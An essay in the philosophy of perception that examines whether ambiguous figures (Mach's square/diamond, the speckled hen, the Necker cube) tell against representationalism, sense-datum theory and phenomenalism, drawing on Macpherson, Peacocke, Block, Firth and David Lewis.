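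Tye might reply that facts are as finely divided as thoughts, so the presence of a square and the presence of a regular diamond are different facts with different effects. Macpherson doubts that causes divide so finely. Someone can accept that Hamish's walking and his walking briskly are different causes, and still deny that a square's coming into view differs from a regular diamond's coming into view. The reply also risks circularity, because if we tell the two facts apart only by the thoughts people have about them, we are using representation to explain causes that were supposed to explain representation.

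### Symmetry, right angles and imposed axes

The representationalist could instead look for some other property that one experience presents and the other doesn't. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had already proposed one. He distinguishes two layers of nonconceptual content. Scenario content specifies how the space around the perceiver is filled, for example with a surface at a certain distance in a certain direction. Protopropositional content presents particular things as having properties or standing in relations, such as being curved or parallel to something. Two experiences can have the same scenario content but present different relations.

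A square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) is symmetrical about the lines *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, which cut its sides in half, and about its two diagonals, which cut its angles in half. Peacocke suggests that people who see the figure as a square experience the symmetry about the sides, and people who see it as a diamond experience the symmetry about the angles. A long rectangle has only the side symmetry and a thin diamond only the angle symmetry, so a representationalist might be able to explain how an experience presents one without the other.

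The two cubes exclude each other, which helps to explain why people see only one at a time. Macpherson objects that the two symmetries are compatible, so it is unclear why people don't simply see a figure with both. She also thinks you can see a square as a square while concentrating on the symmetry of its angles, and the experience then seems to present both symmetries. Her strongest objection uses a lopsided four-sided figure that people can see as either a kite or a distorted square. It has no line of symmetry, so symmetry can't explain the switch.

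A different proposal starts from an experiment by Ferrante, Gerbino and Rock, who found that people judge accurately whether an angle is a right angle if its sides look roughly horizontal and vertical, but not if the angle looks tilted. Perhaps, then, an experience of a square presents right angles, while an experience of a diamond leaves the size of the angles less definite. Ito and Nose (2021) add some support in *A Cube Version of the Square–Diamond Illusion*, where they report that when a square is part of a drawing of a cube, turning it 45 degrees markedly changes how its corner angles look.

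Macpherson accepts that an appeal to right angles could explain Mach's figure. But people can also switch between seeing a thin diamond and seeing a parallelogram, and that figure has no angles close to ninety degrees. Right angles also don't explain why an equilateral triangle can seem to point towards three, seven or eleven o'clock.

The remaining proposal is that the viewer imposes axes on the figure, one for up and down and one for left and right. With one set of axes, a corner of the thin diamond points up. With another set, two of its sides run parallel to the up-down axis, and the viewer sees a parallelogram. The proposal also covers the kite, because it requires neither symmetry nor right angles. Macpherson objects that a viewer could presumably impose new axes on the letter A as well, so the A ought to reverse too, but it doesn't. The representationalist must therefore explain why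 people can impose several sets of axes on only some figures, or why changing the axes changes the experience of only those figures.

### Can axes do the work after all?

Raftopoulos (2011) defends a version of this proposal in *Ambiguous figures and representationalism*. He argues that perceptual content always comes in a Cartesian frame of reference, and that the axes of the frame cut each of Macpherson's figures in different ways, which brings out different properties. For example, we can turn the axes through 45 degrees while keeping the square above fixed.

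| Corner | Position on the original axes | Position on the turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Q | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| R | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| S | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Both columns correctly describe the same four points. In one column, every side is parallel to an axis and no corner lies on an axis, as in a square on its base. In the other, every corner lies on an axis and no side is parallel to an axis, as in a diamond on its point. So the experiences can present different relations even though both present the same shape.

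Independent evidence supports the idea that people use frames like this. *From Grouping to Coupling* describes the vertical and horizontal as an invisible reference frame, which accentuates "sidedness" in the square and "pointedness" in the diamond. The frame need not be fixed to the viewer's head. *Reference Frames and 3-D Shape Perception of Pictured Objects* reviews experiments that separated the viewer's orientation from that of the surroundings. The task and the instructions, among other things, affected which had more influence. A figure can also affect the frame. *Perceived vertical and eye level as one orientation process* (2026) analyses data on how a large tilted square changes what people see as vertical. The change disappears when the square is upright or stands on a corner. This may be because a square in either position already agrees with the viewer's vertical, but opposing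 pulls from its sides could also cancel out.

Macpherson's own discussion suggests an answer for the letter A. She points out that the simple shapes that reverse in this way tend to have a small number of equally good axes. A square has two kinds of good axis, an equilateral triangle has three axes, and an A has only one. If the visual system lines up its frame with a figure's good axes, it can do so in more than one way with the square but in only one way with the A. She mentions the axes as a mark of the ambiguous shapes, not as a defence of representationalism, but her observation comes close to the principle she asks for.

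Her example of the regular octagon shows that this isn't the whole principle. An octagon has eight good axes, yet she says it is not ambiguous. On the frame account, most of those axes make no difference, because an octagon looks the same after a 45-degree turn. That leaves two descriptions, one with a corner at the top and one with a side at the top. They are only 22.5 degrees apart, so perhaps the difference is too slight to produce a noticeable switch. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

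The triangle needs a different treatment because its position relative to the axes is the same whichever of its three corners lies on the up-down axis. The difference between the experiences must therefore lie in how the axes are turned relative to something else. Macpherson suggests that the representationalist could use the viewer's body or the direction of gravity, since experiences do seem to present things as, for instance, being to the viewer's left.

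Uggé stays closer to Peacocke, but applies Peacocke's two layers of content to the duck-rabbit and the cube, not to Mach's figure. For Uggé, the two experiences of the duck-rabbit have the same scenario content, which is why the lines seem unchanged. They differ in the relations they represent among the parts, so the eye points left in one and right in the other. The account suits the duck-rabbit better than the cube, because if scenario content specifies how space is filled, two percepts of the cube that put different corners in front shouldn't have the same scenario content.

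Orlandi's *Visual Switching* (2012) gives attention a larger role. Orlandi argues that people reverse figures by searching them, and that attending to different parts leads the visual system to produce different percepts. She thinks the visual system finds out what is already there, whereas on the usual view it adds an interpretation to what the light provides. Her evidence includes the effects of focus and of frontal-lobe damage on reversals, which also came up with the cube. Whether or not her account explains the cube, whose lines don't contain either depth, it fits Mach's figure well, because the square's sides, corners and both symmetries are there to find.

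### Nickel's grid and the role of attention

Attention may change how things look without changing content, which would be a wider problem for representationalism (also called intentionalism). *Against Intentionalism* (Nickel 2007) uses a three-by-three grid of squares. You can make the four corner squares and the centre stand out, or the other four. The experiences differ, yet no square seems to change its colour, shape or position. Peacocke had used examples of grouping in the 1980s, but Nickel argues that the standard replies to them don't work for the grid.

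One reply is that the experience presents some squares as prominent. Speaks (2010) rejects this in *Attention and Intentionalism*, because calling a square prominent just means that the viewer is attending to it. If representationalists may turn any feature of an experience into something the experience presents, their theory becomes trivial. Such content could also never be incorrect, since no experience could wrongly present the viewer as attending to a square. Accepting it would also undermine one of the main arguments for representationalism, that when we examine our experiences, we notice only things and qualities in the world.

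Speaks proposes instead that attention has a phenomenal character of its own, separate from that of vision. He compares shifting attention across the grid to getting a toothache while looking at it. The total experience changes, but the visual part doesn't, so the content of vision need not change either. He treats Mach's figure the same way, holding that people see the square when they attend to symmetries involving its sides, and the diamond when they attend to symmetries involving its angles. He therefore denies Macpherson's claim that you can see a square as a square while concentrating on its angle symmetry. When he attends to dotted lines joining the opposite corners, he sees the square as a diamond.

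The dot experiment offers a little evidence that attending to a corner favours the diamond, assuming that a dot beside a corner draws attention to it. But about two in five people still answered "square". Nobody recorded where those people were attending, so they may have ignored the dot.

Speaks's proposal preserves the claim that content fixes the phenomenal character of vision, but the change in attention is still a change in what it is like to be the viewer. Anyone who wants to explain all phenomenal character by content must therefore find a content for attention as well, and Speaks thinks the available options involve difficult choices.

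Nanay (2010), in *Attention and perceptual content*, holds that attention always changes the content of experience by making the properties we experience more determinate, as scarlet is more determinate than red. The squares that stand out in the grid are therefore the ones we experience more determinately. Nanay argues that we must see the angles of Mach's figure as right angles to see it as a square, but not to see it as a diamond. People can attend to only a few properties at once, so those attending to what makes the figure a diamond probably see its angles less determinately.

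Unlike Ferrante, Gerbino and Rock, Nanay doesn't tie this to the orientation of the angles. But the parallelogram is still a problem for him, since it has no right angles. He would have to say that its angles look more exact under one percept than under the other, and it isn't obvious why they should.

Jagnow (2011), in *Ambiguous figures and the spatial contents of perceptual experience*, also defends representationalism against counterexamples from reversible figures, but objects to Nanay's explanation of the grid. If attention alone made squares stand out, you could make any combination stand out by attending to it. But when you attend to the upper left and lower right corners, all four corners and the centre stand out together. Nanay (2011), in *Ambiguous figures, attention, and perceptual content*, replies that attention was not meant to be the only factor. Attending to two corners presumably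 activates grouping in the figure, which makes the other squares prominent too. This reply preserves the claim that attention affects content, but it means that grouping explains a good part of what the viewer sees.

Experiments by the psychologist Marisa Carrasco and others give better support for the idea that attention affects how things look. *Visual Prominence and Representationalism* (Ganson and Bronner 2013) reviews them. When a cue drew people's attention to one pattern without an eye movement, they reported that it had more contrast than it really had. Attention also made colours look more saturated, though it didn't change their hue. Because these are differences in how things look, Ganson and Bronner reject Speaks's separation of attention from vision. Experience can also be correct or incorrect about contrast and saturation, so the representationalist can use these differences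 to explain the grid. But the experiments don't support Nanay's stronger claim that attention always makes content more determinate. Looking higher in contrast isn't the same as looking more determinate, and in one experiment large cues didn't improve people's ability to spot a patch of differently oriented lines.

Ganson and Bronner then offer a new argument against representationalism. In an experiment by Prinzmetal and colleagues, people had to judge the orientation of some lines. A cue appeared first, at a random place. People knew it was uninformative, but it caught their attention anyway. When the lines appeared where the cue had been, people answered faster but no more accurately. Ganson and Bronner infer that the lines looked more prominent, although nothing about them looked different. The weak point is the inference from speed to experience. People might respond faster because their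 visual system handled that region first, without any change in how they experienced the lines.

Another option is to explain content by experience. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* considers phenomenal intentionality, the view that phenomenal consciousness gives mental states their content. On that view, attention and grouping affect how things look and so help determine what an experience presents. Two experiences of Mach's figure could then differ in content even if no cause or function distinguishes squares from regular diamonds. But someone who says this has given up Tye's and Dretske's project of explaining experience by content.

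### One shape presented in two ways

Macpherson's argument succeeds against a simple theory on which an experience of Mach's figure presents its shape, and does so only by responding to that shape. The argument is less damaging if experience also presents how a figure lies relative to a frame. The kite, the parallelogram and the triangle all seem to fit that account. The main remaining tasks are to specify which frames people can use for which figures and to explain how an experience comes to present such relations.

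"The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone could know that the morning star is a planet and wonder whether the evening star is one. The philosopher Gottlob Frege said that the two names present the same thing in different ways. Similarly, someone laying tiles could look at a square tile and a tile standing on its corner and wonder whether they have the same shape. Peacocke takes Mach's figure to show that nonconceptual content also includes such ways of presenting things.

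Macpherson thinks this begs the question, because Peacocke assumes that a difference in experience must be a difference in content, which she disputes. She is right that the switch alone doesn't prove a difference in content. But the experiences differ in more than how they feel. An experience that presents a corner as directly above the centre of the figure would be incorrect if someone had turned the tile by two degrees. An experience of the same tile as a tilted square could present its sides as equally steep, and that would be incorrect after the same turn. Each experience can be incorrect in its own way, as an experience with content should be able to be, and both are correct for Mach's figure. If so, the contents differ while the object and its shape remain the same.

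Mach's figure does little to support the argument against translational phenomenalism. It supports premise 1, because one stimulus allows two percepts. But it doesn't support premise 2, that appearance alone fails to settle which object is present. Someone who sees a square and someone who sees a diamond can both be right about the same tile. A phenomenalist who translates "there is a square tile on the wall" only has to allow for both ways the tile can look.

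However, the translation of "there is a regular diamond-shaped tile on the wall" will list exactly the same experiences. If "square" and "regular diamond" mean the same thing, the lists should match. If they differ in meaning, as the names for Venus seem to, a list of every experience a tile could give anyone will not capture the difference.

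## The speckled hen: seeing many spots but no exact number

Suppose Anna looks for a second at a hen standing side-on in good light, with 48 speckles on the side facing her. The hen looks speckled the whole time. Asked how many speckles there were, she can rule out 5 and 500, but she can't say 48. Unlike viewers of the duck-rabbit, who have two definite percepts, Anna has a single percept that seems to leave the exact number of speckles open.

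The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle put the case to Ayer as a problem for sense-data. According to the theory, a sense-datum has exactly the qualities it appears to have. Anna's appears speckled, so it is speckled, and anything speckled has some number of speckles. But it doesn't appear to have any particular number. So either it has 48 speckles without appearing to have 48, or it has speckles but no particular number of them.

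### Ayer's answer and Chisholm's reply

In 1940 Ayer chose the latter. He said that sense-data have no definite number of speckles, so Anna makes no mistake when she fails to give one. Roderick Chisholm replied in 1942 in "The Problem of the Speckled Hen", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* summarises. He thought Ayer's answer could mean two things, both unacceptable. It could mean that "this sense-datum has 48 speckles" is neither true nor false, which breaks the logical law that either a statement or its denial is true. Or it could mean that the sense-datum has many speckles but no specific number. Chisholm compared this to claiming that the Second World War would be won in 1943, but not in any month of 1943.

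The comparison works well against sense-data, because a sense-datum is supposed to really have speckles. It has less force against the idea that experience has content. A war that ends in 1943 must end in some month, but a prediction that it will end in 1943 can leave the month open. Likewise, Anna's experience might present the hen as having some number of speckles without presenting it as having any particular number.

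Chisholm was mainly concerned with certainty. He believed that our knowledge of the world rests on statements about how things appear to us, and that we can be certain of these. Ryle's hen shows that people can easily be wrong about "I seem to see 48 speckles". Chisholm accepted this, and pointed out that most appearances are complicated enough to raise the same problem. On his view, a judgement can be mistaken if it goes beyond what the experience gives, for example by comparing it with other experiences. Only simple statements about appearances, such as "I seem to see something with red speckles", can be foundations for knowledge. Most people recognise a triangle without counting its sides, so "three-sided" may be simple even though "48-speckled" is not.

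This weakens phenomenalism's answer to scepticism, because a translation of "the hen has 48 speckles" that mentions a 48-speckled appearance relies on a statement people can easily get wrong.

### Many speckles, but not any number

The same problem arises in dreams, where there is no real animal. Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams*, describes waking from a dream about a tiger and being unable to say how many stripes it had. Three plausible claims then conflict: the dream image had a definite number of stripes, the dreamer doesn't know the number, and people know everything about their own experiences. Fink thinks the evidence for the dreamer's ignorance is too strong to deny. That leaves three possibilities: the image may have had stripes but no definite number of them, it may have had a number that the dreamer couldn't find out, or there may have been no image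 at all.

On the first diagnosis, Anna's experience of the hen is unspecific. Michael Tye defends a version of this view. He holds that Anna sees all the speckles without seeing each one, whereas Fred Dretske holds that she sees each speckle but isn't aware that there are 48. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen*, thinks either can be right, depending on the case. In his example, a viewer very far from a flock of geese sees only a dark cloud. Closer up, the geese look like dots too small and numerous to follow one by one, which fits Tye's view. Closer still, the viewer can attend to any goose, which fits Dretske's. With only five geese close by, the viewer sees that there are five.

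If Anna experiences a speckle at each of 48 places, her experience is correct only if there is a speckle at each of them. In a sense, her experience therefore specifies a number, even though she hasn't counted the speckles. It leaves the number open only on Tye's account.

Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* (2021), traces the puzzle to an assumption called pictorialism, that we see general properties only by seeing more specific ones. A painter can't paint "many speckles" without painting some number of them. Munton argues that vision differs from painting because it often begins in uncertainty and can pick up general information without the details. Speaks (2016), in *Reply to Jackson and Schellenberg*, offers a way to describe such unspecific content, suggesting that the properties an experience presents can be more or less determinate. It could present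 a laptop straight ahead as having a fairly exact position, and a window at the edge of view as having a much rougher one.

Stazicker (2018), in *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties*, gives a detailed argument for this kind of view, using lines. Suppose line A looks the same length as B, and B looks the same as C, but C looks longer than A. If each experience presented an exact length, and lines that look the same always had the same experienced length, A and C would have to match. Stazicker proposes that we experience ranges instead, and see two lines as different only when their ranges don't overlap. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

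| Line | Length the experience presents (cm) | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.995 to 10.005 | |
| B | 10.002 to 10.012 | Overlaps, so looks the same |
| C | 10.009 to 10.019 | Overlaps, so looks the same |

The ranges for A and C don't overlap, so those two lines look different.

On this account, Anna's experiences of A and B differ in a way she can't notice, so Stazicker must accept that people don't know everything about their own experiences. But someone who accepts that could also hold that experience presents exact lengths and that people notice only differences above a certain size. Stazicker therefore adds that the eye can't register very fine differences, so a line a few thousandths of a centimetre longer would produce the same visual response. Nothing in vision or its effects on behaviour depends on the exact length, so there is no good reason to think that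 the experience presents it. Stazicker grants that this argument isn't decisive.

The argument from eyesight doesn't apply easily to the hen, because Anna's eyes can resolve every speckle. A forty-ninth speckle would probably change how her visual system responded to that patch of feathers. Whether her experience is unspecific about the number depends more on whether she sees the speckles individually or as a texture.

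### Exact, but hard to read

On the second diagnosis, Anna's experience has exactly 48 speckles in it, but she can't tell. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, argue that sensations exist even though we can't always judge all their properties. The natural model for such an experience is a picture. A drawing of a tiger may not show how many stripes the tiger has, because part of the tiger is hidden, but anyone can count the stripes in the drawing.

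George Sperling's 1960 experiment seems to support this diagnosis. He briefly showed people a grid of twelve letters in three rows, and they could name only about four. In another condition, a tone sounded after the grid disappeared to tell them which row to report, and they named that row almost perfectly. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, so they must have had information about all of them. Ned Block concludes that people experienced all the letters but could access only a few. But the information identifying each letter might have been unconscious until the tone. In that case, people may have experienced letters without experiencing which letters they were, or had no experience of letters at all before the tone.

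Fink argues that the unspecific diagnosis is the weakest of the three. If the experience had no definite number, people should say so. Instead they hesitate, as people do when there is an answer they don't know. This objection is stronger for the dream than for the hen, because the hen has an exact number of speckles and Anna will naturally take "how many?" as a question about the hen.

Fink also objects that it proves little to say that the content leaves the number open, because almost every representation leaves something open. "The cat is on the mat", for example, doesn't specify the cat's breed. To conclude that what it is like to see the hen is itself indefinite, one has to assume strong representationalism, the view that phenomenal character is grounded in content or identical with it. That is a fair point, though a representationalist will readily accept the assumption. Another objection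 is that pictures can't show stripes without showing some number of them, so if experience is like a picture, it must be definite too. Munton would reject that premise.

Finally, Fink argues that if people don't know everything about their experiences, the conflict goes away, and there is no need to suppose that the experiences are unspecific as well. This would be persuasive if the only reason to believe in unspecific experiences were to protect our knowledge of them. But Stazicker gives up the claim that we have that knowledge and argues for unspecific experience on other grounds.

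### Less experience than it seems

The third diagnosis is that Anna experiences much less than she supposes. The best evidence for it comes from things people miss. When Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, about half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. In experiments on change blindness, a picture alternates with an altered copy of itself, with a blank in between. People can take up to 50 seconds to find the change, though they have the impression of seeing the whole scene throughout. Perhaps Anna likewise experiences a few speckles near where she is looking and only believes she experiences the rest.

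These results show what people notice and can report, which isn't always what they experience. The people who missed the gorilla might have experienced it but failed to register or remember it. Anna can find any speckle she attends to, but that doesn't prove she experienced it beforehand, just as finding the fridge light on whenever someone opens the door doesn't prove it was on before. Fink doubts that any one diagnosis fits every case and would decide each on its own evidence.

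### Attention and precision

Experiments have found that attention makes shapes look larger and colours more saturated, which could mean that it distorts what we see. Stazicker (2011), in *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, argues that it need not if experience is unspecific. For example, an experience could first present a 10-centimetre line as between 8 and 11 centimetres long, then as between 9 and 12. The line would look longer, yet both experiences would be correct.

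In *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015), Block calls the width of such a range its precision, and argues that ranges can't explain what experience is like. His argument uses striped patches of different contrast, which is the difference in brightness between their light and dark parts. When people look at a cross in the middle of a page, a patch of 30% contrast above it looks about the same as a patch of 10% contrast to one side. When they look directly at the patches, the two are clearly different. If both glimpses from the cross were correct and had the same content, that content would have to cover the range from 10% to 30%. Looking directly at the patches should then narrow the range. But Block cites evidence that vision represents contrast about as precisely away from the centre of gaze, and without attention, as at the centre with attention. So the experience becomes more definite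 while its content doesn't, which is incompatible with representationalism.

Block considers the reply that two ranges can be equally wide and still differ. But people looking directly at patches of 22% and 28% see a definite difference, and twenty-point ranges around those values would mostly overlap. On Stazicker's rule, patches with overlapping ranges should look the same. The argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence about precision and on a principle linking how definite an experience is to how narrow its content is. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* denies that Block has shown that representationalists must accept this principle. But representationalists can't just assume that attention sharpens content, because Bronner, in *Representationalism and the Determinacy of Visual Content*, finds the existing arguments for this inconclusive.

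Jung (2026), in *Beyond Veridicality*, suggests that a percept's content includes attention's role in guiding action, so two percepts can differ in content even if neither is an illusion. This would help representationalists, but only by extending content beyond what can be correct or incorrect, and most of them began by limiting it to that.

### Does experience carry confidence?

In 2016 John Morrison proposed that experiences assign degrees of confidence. His example is someone walking towards you from far away. At first it looks as if it might be Isaac, then as if it probably is, and at last you are sure. Most philosophers would say that your beliefs become more confident because your experience gets clearer, but Morrison holds that the experience itself assigns a higher probability to the person being Isaac. On this view, Anna's experience might assign a probability of a few per cent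 to there being 48 speckles, about the same to 50, and zero to 500.

Denison (2017) replies that confidence belongs to the outcome of a decision about which category something falls into, and that experience has only precision. Anna's experience could then be imprecise about the number without carrying any confidence. She would become confident or doubtful only when someone asked, say, whether there were more than forty. In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison answers that most of this disagreement is about words. The real disputes, he thinks, are whether perception sorts things into categories automatically and whether a blurry view of a sharp picture differs in itself from a sharp view of a blurry one. In *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, Vindrola and Raleigh (2020) conclude that the orthodox accounts are still preferable for now. In later work, Morrison looks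 for evidence in the brain and finds it supportive but not decisive.

People's reports of their own certainty are a doubtful guide here. Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, found that people who expected a strong signal felt more confident and rated what they saw as more vivid, although their judgements were no more accurate. Olawole-Scott (2025) pursues the question further in a doctoral thesis. Whether expectations change how definite things look or only the ratings, a vivid impression of the hen wouldn't show that Anna's visual system had precise information about it.

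### One indefinite reading

The hen gives some support to premise 2, that appearance alone doesn't settle which object is present, because a hen with 47 or 49 speckles would have looked much the same to Anna at a glance. But a phenomenalist can translate "the hen has 48 speckles" by describing what it would be like to count them. Someone who pointed to each speckle in turn would reach 48, and each step requires only the experience of one more speckle, which is simple enough to satisfy Chisholm.

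The duck-rabbit is ambiguous, like "meet me at the bank", whereas Anna's experience, if the first diagnosis is right, is unspecific, like "meet me in the afternoon". A figure can have both features, as the Necker cube does if viewers see which corner is nearer but not exactly how much nearer. But the duck-rabbit can reverse repeatedly while each percept is definitely of one animal or the other, and Anna's hen never reverses. So a drawing's having several definite readings doesn't show that any one experience of it is indefinite. Showing that takes separate evidence, which is still disputed in the hen's case.

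## The reversing cube and the sense-datum theory: does anything stay the same?

When the Necker cube reverses, the percept changes but the drawing stays the same. Many sense-datum theorists thought that part of the viewer's experience also stays the same. On their view, the viewer is aware of one pattern of black and white patches throughout and only the interpretation changes, so the cube has a single appearance. On the rival view it has two appearances, each with a different corner in front. A phenomenalist who wants to translate claims about objects into claims about appearances needs to know whether an appearance is the unchanging pattern or the cube as seen in one orientation.

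### Colour patches or apparent objects

Roderick Firth's *Sense Data and the Percept Theory* (1949) compares the sense-datum theory with the percept theory. Sense-datum theorists held that sight makes us directly aware only of a few qualities, mainly colour and shape, so someone in a warm room who looks at a snowy mountain is directly aware of white but not of cold. For H. H. Price, seeing a tomato involves being aware of a red, round, bulgy patch and accepting that a tomato is there. Locke and Berkeley had thought that awareness of the patch comes first and a quick inference follows. Most of Firth's contemporaries thought that the awareness and the acceptance occur together.

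Firth defends what he calls the Percept Theory, which he finds in William James, John Dewey and the Gestalt psychologists. On this theory, Anna's experience presents her with an apparent tomato and has no separate layer of patches. The apparent tomato's redness, smoothness and even sweetness all belong to it in the same way. In a note from the 1960s, Firth explains that the dispute is about which words can fill the blank in "it looks as if I am seeing ...", and doesn't depend on treating apparent tomatoes as special objects. Both sides allow "a white triangular patch", but only the percept theorist allows "a mountain capped with snow" as a description of the experience itself.

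One of Firth's arguments begins with depth. Locke and Berkeley thought that what we strictly see is flat, but Price said that the sense-datum of a tomato has some depth. Firth thinks it is then a small step to admit qualities such as gracefulness, and another to admit the coldness of the snow. But someone could stop at depth, because a three-dimensional shape is still a shape, whereas coldness isn't.

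Firth's other argument is stronger. In a dark cellar, a tomato's sense-datum should be grey, though the tomato may still look red. If Anna were aware of both the grey and the red, she would be conscious of two colours at once whenever she looked at it, and Firth finds no such doubling in experience. The theory would have a similar problem with the cube, because Anna would be conscious of a flat pattern and a solid cube in the same place. If a sense-datum can have depth, as Price thought, the doubling goes away, but then the sense-datum itself seems to change when the cube reverses.

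### Perceptual reduction

Firth thinks careful observers believed in the patches because they relied on a procedure he calls perceptual reduction. If someone asked him what he saw on his desk, he would say "a sheet of white paper". If a philosopher asked him what he *really* saw, he would say "a patch of pale yellow", because the paper is under artificial light. He has to stop seeing the paper in the ordinary way to give the second answer.

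Reduction has two stages. First the apparent object becomes less definite, so a tomato with worm holes might become a tomato with some sort of holes, then a round thing. Eventually something new appears, a patch of colour whose qualities may conflict with those of the tomato. Someone who reduces the cube would attend to each small piece of line or paper by itself until they no longer saw a cube.

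Artists do something similar. *Is artists' perception more veridical?* explains that a distant car has to be smaller than a nearby child in a realistic drawing, although we perceive the car as larger. *‘Seeing’ proximal representations* describes a related distinction, drawn by the psychologist Irvin Rock, between a "proximal mode" of perception, concerned with features of the flat image on the retina, and a "constancy mode", concerned with the real features of objects.

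According to the Exposure Hypothesis, reduction uncovers something that was in the experience all along. C. D. Broad compared sense-data to print. Readers attend to the meaning and don't explicitly notice the letters, but proof-readers can. Firth replies that reduction replaces one experience with another, and that nothing shows the new experience was part of the old one. A tomato looks different to a hungry child and to a heckler who wants to throw it at a politician. Nobody supposes that adopting the child's attitude would reveal a hidden part of the heckler's experience, so Firth asks why adopting the reducing attitude should reveal one.

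Price complained that if analysing an experience destroys it, thought becomes impossible. Firth answers that people can examine an experience without reducing it, and that he reached his own conclusions this way. But Price also examined his experience and came to a different view.

Firth still finds a use for the phrase "two interpretations of the same sensory core", which he takes to mean that if someone reduced both experiences, the results would be exactly alike. The two percepts of the cube could therefore share a core in this sense even though neither contains one. He also does not have to deny that viewers see the lines as unchanged, because the lines can belong to both percepts, in the same places, without forming a separate layer.

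### Change of percept and percept of change

In *Percepts and Color Mosaics in Visual Experience* (1966), David Lewis tries to show that the Exposure Hypothesis can be true even if Firth is right about percepts. He starts from Firth's theory and treats every difference in how things look as a change of percept. On this view, if Anna sees a reversing cube as slanting up and then as slanting down, she has two different percepts. She also gets a new percept when she counts the speckles on a hen, because Lewis takes her percept before the count to be unspecific about their number.

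A change of percept is different from a percept of change, which is an experience of something in the world changing. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a lamp flickers too fast to follow, Anna sees a change, but things look the same afterwards. If she watches the minute hand of a clock, it eventually looks to be in a new place, but she never sees it move.

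David Lewis defines a modification as a sudden change of percept with no corresponding percept of change. The word "sudden" excludes the minute hand.

| What happens | Change of percept? | Percept of change? | Modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches off the lamp | Yes | Yes | No |
| The lamp flickers too fast to follow | No | Yes | No |
| The minute hand creeps forward | Yes | No | No, too slow |
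| Anna notices a snake in the grass | Yes | No | Yes |
| The cube reverses | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row assumes that viewers don't see the cube move. If the reversal looked to someone like a real movement of the cube, it would not be a modification. The two percepts might still be connected in another way, since the viewer could reduce the first to a flat pattern and then let the second cube appear.

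Two experiences are modification-equivalent if a chain of actual or possible experiences connects them, and each link in the chain is a modification in one direction or the other. The links may require more concentration than the person actually has. The chain matters because some modifications are irreversible. Once Anna notices the snake, for example, she can't go back to not noticing it. But the experience she has and the one she would have had otherwise are still equivalent, because each is at most one modification away from her experience just before she noticed.

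Modification equivalence sorts all of a person's visual experiences into separate classes. The two percepts of the cube and the flat pattern that Anna reaches by reduction belong to the same class.

### One class, two percepts

To make sense of the older theory, David Lewis needs one more claim, the Distribution Premise. This is the claim that every class contains pure colour-mosaic experiences, and that all those in one class are of the same mosaic. A pure colour-mosaic experience is one that Anna could report completely by saying which colour she sees in each direction. So whether Anna starts from seeing the cube with C in front or with F in front, she arrives at the same pattern of black and white, whichever route she takes.

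He expects this because he supposes that modifications come from the viewer and that other sudden changes come from the light. Each class would then contain the experiences possible under one pattern of light, and each pattern would have its own mosaic. But the premise is only about experiences, so in principle someone could test it without knowing anything about light.

If the premise is true, there are two reasonable ways to say when experiences are of the same kind. Anna could require that they contain exactly the same percepts, in which case the reversal gives her a new kind of experience, or only that they be modification-equivalent, in which case the kind stays the same. On the second option, reduction also leaves the experience the same, as the Exposure Hypothesis says, and every experience then counts as an experience of some definite colour mosaic.

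Neither classification is a coarser version of the other. Anna might glance at two patches of grass and have the same percept of tall brown grass both times, though only one patch has a snake that she could notice. These glances aren't modification-equivalent. Modification-equivalence thus depends partly on what a person could go on to see, much as Mill's account of matter depends on possible sensations.

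This gives the older theory only limited support. David Lewis points out that it would be just as true to call every experience a non-mosaic experience, because each class contains those too. One could equally describe Anna's whole class by the cube with C in front. He prefers the mosaic only because it is convenient for comparing experiences and explaining their causes. He also denies that the cube's depth is a judgement added to what the senses give, since the nearness of C counts as given just as much as the blackness of the lines. He agrees with Firth about this, and it holds however the experiences are classified.

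### Does each class have one mosaic?

David Lewis calls the premise empirical. In the abstract printed in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he says only that the premise is plausible and concludes that any experience is indistinguishable from a colour-mosaic experience "for some practical purposes".

The premise fails only if two ways of seeing the same figure lead to two different mosaics. It doesn't require a mosaic to match the light point by point, so some well-known illusions that look like counterexamples are consistent with it. *Perception of Elasticity in the Kinetic Illusory Object with Phase Differences* describes one of these, neon colour spreading, in which people see a tint on blank space between coloured segments. A tint that always appeared under that light would be compatible with the premise.

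The Kanizsa square is a better test. It consists of four circles, each with a quarter missing, arranged so that the gaps suggest the corners of a square. According to *Perception of illusory contours in children and adults*, a viewer might see just the four circles or a whole square whose edges cross blank paper. Seeing an edge there would not by itself change the mosaic, which contains only colours in directions. But suppose that someone who sees the square also sees its inside as whiter than the page, and still does when attending to small regions one at a time. If the inside looked no whiter after the same reduction from the four circles, the class would contain two mosaics. Asking people to match the brightness of the inside and the outside, starting from each way of seeing the figure, would help to settle whether it does.

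Attention raises a similar difficulty, because it can make a pattern look higher in contrast, and a shift of attention is a modification. If Anna reduced a page of grey stripes while attending mostly to the left, she might reach a different mosaic than if she attended mostly to the right. David Lewis could require her to attend equally to every region, which is possible in principle if not in practice. But the mosaic would then depend on a particular way of attending, so it is harder to regard it as what was there before she attended to anything.

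The definition of a modification is also too broad. When Anna glances from the cube to the window, her percept changes suddenly, yet she doesn't see anything in the room change. The glance therefore counts as a modification, and her experiences of the cube and the window fall into one class although they lead to quite different mosaics. Requiring her to keep her eyes and head still would fix this, but it would bring her body into a definition that was supposed to refer only to experiences. Ruling out the *feeling* of moving one's eyes would keep the definition limited to experiences, though people make small eye movements without feeling them.

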